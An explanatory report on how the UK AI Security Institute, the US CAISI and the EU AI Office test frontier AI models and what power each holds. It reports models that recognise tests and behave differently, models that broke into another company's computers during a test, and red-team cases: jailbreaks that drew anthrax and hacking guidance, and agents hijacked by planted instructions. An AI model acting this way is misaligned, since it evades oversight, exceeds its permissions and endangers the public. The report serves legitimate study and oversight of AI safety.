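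In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its website describes a research organisation with a special structure that lets it "operate like a startup". The site promises recruits large computing resources, priority access to the best models and a close-knit team. This is advertising, so it shows the identity managers want to project, which may differ from what staff believe.

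The institute's hiring matches its advertising. In 2025 the civil service recruitment regulator listed 15 senior appointments there, ten of them for engineers, researchers or data scientists. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard computer scientist who turned down the technology industry in San Francisco, leads the team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, a job few ministries would give someone his age.

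### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, which takes time. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute asked the Commission, which regulates these appointments, for help.

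The law allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Senior exemptions normally need individual approval, but the Commission and the institute piloted "class approvals". The Commission first agrees what type of role the institute may fill and how it must assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute then picks people within those limits without asking again. Afterwards it reports the appointments, and the Commission checks that it kept to the conditions. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

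The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists senior appointments across government between April and October 2025. The institute made 15 of the 33. All 15 were temporary appointments of 24 months, while the other 18 were secondments to other parts of government. The list leaves out junior staff and people whose names the Commission withheld, so it does not show what share of the institute's staff is on short contracts.

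Pay is the other obstacle to recruitment. Staff below the institute's senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the department advertised in early 2026 for a director general to lead 500 people and oversee the institute, at a salary of up to £174,000. A researcher at the institute can therefore earn nearly as much as the official two levels above them. But AI companies still pay far more, and many staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars to do what some call a government "tour of duty".

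However, if the 15 appointments began around the dates on the Commission's list, they will all end between April and October 2027 unless the institute extends them. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies that year and wants the institute's help with an international agreement on AI. Short contracts also give staff less reason to learn how government works, as Gailmard and Patty's model of expertise would predict.

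The institute clearly attracts experts, but whether it keeps them is much harder to tell because there seem to be no published figures for departures. The New York Times put the institute's workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, while the institute claims on its website to have over 100 technical staff. Turnover and average length of service would be easy to release and better evidence than the CVs of new recruits.

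Staff have built some of what they know into software, so that knowledge will remain when they leave. Several other national institutes and independent testing organisations now use Inspect, the institute's free tool for testing AI models. A newcomer who knows Inspect can rerun a predecessor's test, but will probably lack the predecessor's judgement about which tests to run.

The institute's recruitment also makes it difficult to separate the effects of culture from those of law and money. Its technical culture depends on the people it hires, and it could not have hired many of them without a legal exemption and unusually high salaries. Another ministry team that wanted to work like a laboratory, but had to follow the ordinary rules, might not be able to hire the people it needed.

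### Changes at the top

The institute has changed leaders often. Ollie Ilott, a former director, became the department's interim director general for AI in August 2025. The director general oversees AI regulation and the institute, which looks for dangers in the technology, and also carries out the government's plan to spread the use of AI.

By May 2026 Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. Henry de Zoete had the job by September, and by November he shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell.

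Jade Leung provided more continuity. She helped set up the institute, became its chief technology officer, and served as the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would stay on as vice-chair and advise the government's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the taskforce of 2023. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

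Leung's two jobs had connected the testers directly to the prime minister. That connection matters more for the institute than it would for a regulator, because persuading ministers is one of the institute's few ways to get anything done. The government said it would appoint a new adviser on AI, who might not also work at the institute. It is too early to tell whether the changes have affected the institute's work, though its most prominent warning so far came two months after Leung stepped back.

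### What the testers found

Davies's team is a red team, which means it plays the part of an attacker. In May 2026 The New York Times watched four testers try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, but eventually gave detailed instructions after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

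The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence of the testers' skill, but it does not help in choosing between developers, since they all fail. The time it takes to break a model's safeguards is more informative. A model that takes a skilled team six hours to break is safer than one that takes ten minutes, and tracking these times would show whether safeguards are improving.

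The testers also measure what models can do without restrictions. One exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

The institute tracks the trend by estimating the longest hacking task a model can finish on its own, measured by how long a person would need. It has revised its estimate of how quickly this length doubles. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the first two figures below. The third comes from Tom Quinn's report of a government warning in April 2026 and may use a slightly different measure of ability.

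| Estimate | Time to double | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original trend | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| By February 2026 | Under 5 months | More than 5 times |
| April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

The institute has since found that the strongest newer models are improving faster still. A government that planned its cyber defences around the first estimate would have expected the length of the tasks models can complete to roughly triple in a year. At the rates in the later figures, it would grow five to eight times.

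In tests of hacking ability, the recent Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a model has a dangerous ability, the institute usually asks the developer to strengthen its safeguards. This helps little once people have their own copies of the model, so a shorter gap leaves less time for other defences.

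The institute's best-known test was of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. No other government body outside the United States received access for safety testing. The institute published its results six days after the announcement and, according to the law firm Wiggin, found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

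The institute confirmed a danger that Anthropic had already recognised. But a government has good reason to want a second opinion on a company's account of its own product, especially when that account is also good publicity. Ministers quickly used the result. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that had required rare expertise, and urged them to strengthen their defences.

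Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a weakness in testing that skill and legal power cannot fully remove. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six ways of governing AI and places the institute among those facing the widest gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. Rost argues that forcing companies to disclose more will not solve the problem where the gap is this wide. He acknowledges that his six cases cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of weak institutional design, because the bodies that oversee the most capable models are also the newest and least powerful. The institute is studying whether models recognise tests, so its staff know that a reassuring result may be misleading.

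### What developers changed

Davies says the testers share their results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The institute therefore gets companies to change their products even though it can't order them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

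Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They get free help from experts at breaking their products, and they would rather learn of a flaw from the institute than from a criminal. Their interests diverge from the institute's when a fix is expensive. Patching a safeguard may take days, while delaying a profitable model for months would cost far more. Davies's account includes no case in which the institute asked for a long delay and got one, which would be a much stronger test of its influence.

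The institute also depends on developers for information. Its researchers do not get information about how companies trained the leading models, whereas a bank examiner can ask to see loan files. They can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but it is harder for them to work out why, or to judge whether a fix has removed the cause or only blocked one way of getting those answers.

### The dispute over access in September 2026

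In 2026 the US government began to control who could use new American models. At one point it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. Ed Davey, an opposition leader, raised the report in Parliament with Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged the risks AI posed to national security. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold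 new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

Politico explained why on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official who said the aim was to secure American systems first. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. But the institute had tested the original Mythos in April, though American agencies may have finished testing it by then.

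A British official confirmed the story the next day, and de Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to reach more international partners as quickly as possible. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the company withheld any model.

The White House soon reversed its request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days before the report, President Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

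Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had begun withholding models before the first report, so the institute probably lacked access to some of them for longer.

The institute lost its chance to test some new models before release because of a decision in Washington, and regained access because of another. Its staff, budget and methods stayed much the same throughout. This episode counts against the view that culture matters more than powers or political backing, because even good testers cannot find faults in a model they do not have. Their culture may still determine how much they find once they have access.

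A British law requiring access might not have helped much either. An American company required by British law to give access, but asked by its own government not to, might have postponed selling the model in Britain. A law would at least have given Anthropic more to lose by refusing, whereas in September it risked only some bad publicity.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the dangers of recent AI progress (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, he read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee. The MP who had asked about the subject included the transcript in an article (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

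De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main warning was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

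Burnham used stronger language than the directors, whose warning was careful, as one would expect from people who think of themselves as scientists. He told the committee that self-improving AI seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months, and his office quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Most of the headlines reported his summary rather than the directors' warning.

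The government's response was substantial, at least on paper. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, based on four principles:

- People can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
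- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government also offered its expertise to other countries, and to companies that want an independent evaluation. The recent Budget provided another £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

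The letter was only one reason for this. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said AI had probably helped the attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. The institute gave him an authoritative account of the danger when he already wanted to act.

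Nothing in the announcement would force a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. The government promised to pass a cyber security bill, but it mainly covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, as the institute had been doing for three years. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a Burnham government should deliver them.

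Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies, and that some of their leaders were worried enough to want governments to intervene. He had also suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. That would give the experts a better view than the institute has now, but without a law each company could still decide whom to admit and what the experts could publish.

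### Whether goodwill limits what the institute says

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" and say its technical staff are its most critical asset. Other governments seem to agree, since ten have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year.

The institute's influence abroad resembles what Carpenter called the FDA's conceptual power. If most testers rely on Inspect, the institute helps decide what counts as a proper test of a dangerous ability, and its proposed G20 standards could extend that influence. But the FDA could also keep a drug off the market, so companies had to take its definition of a proper trial seriously.

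The institute depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them in public, since a developer could respond by withholding its next model. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. It may do this to protect its access, or because publishing instructions for breaking a chatbot's defences before the developer has repaired them would be reckless. An outsider cannot easily tell which reason applies to a particular report.

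There is some evidence that the testers are not too timid. They have disclosed that every leading model failed their tests, and their directors told the prime minister that current safety methods may not be good enough. But both statements are about the whole industry, which is safer than saying that one company's model is much worse than its rivals' and should not be on sale. A parliamentary committee could check this by comparing the institute's private reports to developers with what it later published. If the published versions were consistently milder for reasons unrelated to security, the critics would be right.

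People also move between the institute and the industry. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He gave up a large gain, because the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The official committee that reviewed the appointment noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI industry as prime minister. Neither man's case shows that the testers were lenient with Anthropic. Staff on two-year contracts may be under more pressure, since the companies they test are the obvious places to look for their next job. But finding a serious flaw in a famous model would also impress a future employer.

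The other main criticism is that the 2025 change of remit left out harms that are already happening. A model that unfairly rejects job applicants or benefit claimants can hurt many people even if it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. But the remit is still wider than the new name suggests. The institute still studies how AI can manipulate people, and published a study showing that chatbots can shift political opinions. After the change, it also hired a data scientist for "societal resilience" and a lead engineer for "societal impacts".

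Ministers, not the institute's testers, decided to drop bias from its priorities. The staff could be as curious and rigorous as before and still miss a discriminatory model, because looking for one is no longer a central part of their job. Other British regulators can investigate a biased system once an employer or a government department is using it, but by then the system may already have turned people away.

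## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Like its British counterpart, the American institute tests advanced AI models but has no legal powers over their developers. Its budget is about an eighth the size. Both countries created their institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed again in autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. Because politicians changed the institute's mission but kept it within NIST, the case can help show which of its habits depended on political direction.

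### A measurement agency as host

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. About 3,400 people work there, in fields from physics to information technology, and its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. It develops reliable ways to measure things and publishes voluntary guidance for companies. It does not license AI products or fine their makers. A NIST report on AI standards describes the American approach as "private sector-led".

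NIST's staff usually publish a draft, invite comments and revise it. A typical reply is *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from SIIA, a software trade association with nearly 400 members. It was addressed to Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, and commented on a draft about preventing the misuse of powerful models. The institute later issued a second draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a different draft until March 2026, and gave its aim as the "voluntary adoption" of consistent ways to test language models.

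This way of working probably helped the institute get access to models. A company risks little by showing its models to people who cannot punish it, and customers take a neutral measurement agency's results seriously. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models voluntarily. The institute also attracted Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had led a team at OpenAI. He has since left to run a nonprofit research centre, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

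But a host like NIST cannot force a developer to fix anything. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, contrasts the institute with the federal agency for car safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. NIST can test AI models and publish the results, but it cannot make a standard binding. It is also part of the Commerce Department, whose head can reorganise it, and it is awkward for an agency with a mission to promote American industry to announce that an American product is dangerous.

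### From safety to standards and competition

The institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order and had no statute to protect it, so the next president could change it without Congress's approval. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI. People expected it to shift from making AI safe to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

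Trump's AI Action Plan then required CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results, compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track how widely people were adopting foreign systems. CAISI also had to look for security flaws and foreign influence in those systems. It became American companies' main government contact for testing.

CAISI kept testing American models too. In May 2026 the government announced that more companies would submit models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI. The tests would focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, justified the work in terms familiar to NIST scientists, saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI. Although CAISI's name no longer included the word "safety", its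 tests still covered several of the dangers that had worried the Biden administration.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation under the new mission in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests.

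| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost for similar performance | One American model was 35% cheaper on average |
| Agents following malicious instructions planted by an attacker | 12 times more likely with DeepSeek's most secure model |
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common trick to get past safeguards | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for American models |
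| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives repeated | Four times as many for DeepSeek |

The security findings are the most useful, because a business that builds an agent on DeepSeek could lose passwords or end up running malware. Both happened when agents were hijacked in the simulation. CAISI warned about the danger in general terms, without waiting for a particular company to be attacked, so this counts as detection. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones is weaker, because it comes from a comparison with a single American model. The 8% figure is not very reassuring, since it concerns one common trick, and the British red team got past the safeguards of every leading model it tested.

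Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later reports were less triumphant. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's, but added that the release signalled "growing depth" in China's AI sector. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but was eight months behind the US frontier overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

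That estimate comes from a statistical method that combines many benchmarks into one score. The method takes into account that some tasks are harder than others, and sets the scale so that

odds of solving a task = odds for the weaker model × 10^(d/400)

where d is the difference between two models' scores. Suppose that a model has an even chance of solving a task, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 200 points ahead has odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% chance, and one 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. CAISI can then see how long ago the best American models had the score that a Chinese model has now. The answer depends on the choice of benchmarks, which is why the British institute could find a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability at around the same time without contradicting CAISI.

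In July 2026 the two institutes tested Moonshot's next model together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for letting anyone download it. The testers reused the British tests' 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and also used a benchmark in which models exploit real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser.

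| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Overall score for exploiting browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws exploited far enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41, on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. They also said a real attack would be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

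### What developers and governments did about it

In the clearest public example of a fix, also from September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. As in Britain, a company accepted free help with a problem that took little work to fix.

CAISI had less obvious influence over Chinese developers and their customers. DeepSeek's models became more capable after the first report, and CAISI cannot stop anyone from using them. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys products for the federal government, CAISI now supports the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement. This may give its findings more influence, because a company with a poor result could lose government customers.

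Other parts of the government took the most forceful action when they imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Nothing on the public record connects the export controls to a CAISI test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. That is too harsh if outcomes include minor repairs, but it fairly describes CAISI's influence over whether a model goes on sale.

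### Money, staff and directors

CAISI gets $10 million a year. If each specialist cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. ABC News calls the organisation tiny and mentions departures, but nobody seems to have published its headcount or the number of departures. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests at least one large developer finds its work useful.

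The changes at the top are better documented.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns left after four days as director | Partly the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer |
| July | Chris Fall resigned as director after three months | None given |
| July | Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director as well | Fall's resignation |
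| October | The White House planned to take over three senior officials | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |

Axios reported that Burns was pushed out, and Transformer says the White House did it. Fall's later resignation is harder to interpret. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026) noted that nobody had explained why he was leaving. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported Raman's appointment. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

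Burns's removal matters because a testing institute's culture depends heavily on whom it hires, as the British case showed. The White House removed a respected researcher at least partly because of where he had worked. A technical organisation will struggle to recruit experts if experience at a leading developer can count against them.

### The White House takes control

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed several agencies to decide which models were powerful enough to need special assessment. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). That control could weaken CAISI more than its lack of legal powers does, because CAISI gets flaws fixed mainly by telling developers about them.

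A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for publication to resume, arguing that open findings help the research community. Congress asked more questions in August.

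The pause was partial. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists assessments published after the order for three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All the model assessments it lists since the 2025 renaming are of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. One reason may be that American companies share unreleased models in confidence. The Action Plan also required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and these reports suited an administration that wanted to show an American lead.

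The government has kept other information from the public too. In May the Commerce Department deleted part of a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, in which CAISI has a role. A month later it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September the government agreed to release documents about the framework after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, but in November it declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

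After Trump announced that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump also backed self-regulation by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

Control was already moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who leads science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials due to move in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

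### The arguments for and against the change

The administration mainly argues that the people who test models should work closely with those who decide what to do about them. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. These problems were probably real, since at least three parts of government had a claim to the work, including the NSA, which has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. Some supporters also think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

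There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help attackers, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a measurement agency does not. Cairncross's office evidently took testing seriously, because in September it asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them.

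Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public's interest. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government needs to rebuild its own expertise. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result, but if officials can choose which results to publish, they can mislead the public even when the published results are accurate.

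The administration could have improved coordination without hiding the framework or leaving CAISI without a permanent director. It could also have protected national security while publishing a summary of each test of an American model, with the dangerous details removed. Moving three officials to the White House may speed up decisions, as Bowman hopes her cuts to bank supervision will, but it doesn't give the remaining testers more computers or colleagues.

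### Which habits survived

NIST's way of working stayed the same under all three names. In October 2026, CAISI joined the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in publishing ten practices for dealing with AI agents that go out of control. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes all ten as voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a related meeting that attracted more than 400 people from government, industry and universities.

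In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. The AI Safety Institute could have published the same document in 2024, apart from the "SI" in the title.

Joint testing with Britain also survived. Under Biden, the two institutes had tested a model together before its release, and they worked together again on Kimi K3. The caution in the Kimi K3 report is the best evidence that a measurement culture still matters at CAISI. The testers noted that the model's overall score was less certain than the others because it came from only one benchmark, even though a simpler message about China's lag would have suited their political leaders better.

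However, few of these habits conflicted with what the White House wanted. Voluntary guidance suits a president who favours self-regulation, and the Action Plan had prompted the work on AI incidents. When officials objected to Burns's appointment and to some public reports, they quickly got their way. CAISI's staff cannot have changed their shared assumptions in the week between the executive order and the reported pause, so culture does not explain the pause.

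This counts against the ranking version of the claim. NIST's culture shaped how CAISI carried out and described its tests, while political leaders decided who ran it, which countries' models it reported on and who could see the results. But the evidence is better on what CAISI published than on what it found. CAISI may have found as many flaws in American models after June 2026 as before, and developers may have fixed them privately. Some staff also left, which could explain part of any decline in its work.

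## The European AI Office

The European AI Office can require a developer to provide access to a model and make repairs, while CAISI can only request access and suggest repairs. The office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI first admitted that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Anthropic reported similar incidents days before that date. By early December the office had sent both companies questions but had not opened a formal investigation. The office has strong powers but little experience of testing models, the reverse of the British institute.

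### What the office can do

The AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It oversees the makers of general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The AI Act requires all makers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their makers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

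| Power | What it allows | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Require documents and answers | Used since 24 August |
| Evaluate models | Test a model, or appoint outside experts to do it | No evaluation announced |
| Order changes | Make a company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No order announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine |

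The power to evaluate models goes much further than the powers of the British or American testers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company may have to hand over source code and model weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Testers can get the same access as the company's own employees, and the Commission can make the company switch off any logs that would show what the testers were doing. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if a breach of the Act looks likely at first sight.

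These powers legally belong to the Commission, not the office. Politicians nominated by national governments head the Commission, and the office has no statutory independence from them. A data protection authority does have statutory independence, at least on paper.

### Staff and the two empty posts

When the office opened in 2024, Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, spoke of its "140 talented women and men", according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. It has since met that target. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had over 140 staff by mid-2026, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

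In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety unit had 36 people. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies three days later. The safety unit would have roughly doubled if all of them had joined it, but The New York Times still counted about 40 people there in late September.

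The senior technical posts took far longer to fill. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* reported that only the head of AI safety and the lead scientific adviser were missing. The Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that this was a mistake, because other scientists would not want to join an office without a well-qualified scientific leader. The Commission found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions and advertised the job more widely at the end of 2024. It received dozens of applications but still had no adviser in May 2025 (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, 2025).

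The safety unit had no head until December 2025, about 18 months after the office opened. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, describes Delescluse as having two decades of experience in digital policy. The adviser arrived only as enforcement began in 2026. This time the Commission chose an outside scientist, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, who studies how to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended.

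Pay and contracts probably made recruitment harder. The Commission must follow the EU's fixed salary scales, so it can't set a special rate for AI researchers as the British institute does. In 2024 it recruited technology specialists as contract agents, who can usually work there for at most six years. That is much longer than the 24-month appointments in Britain, and long enough to learn how the Commission works. Turnover figures would show whether people stay that long.

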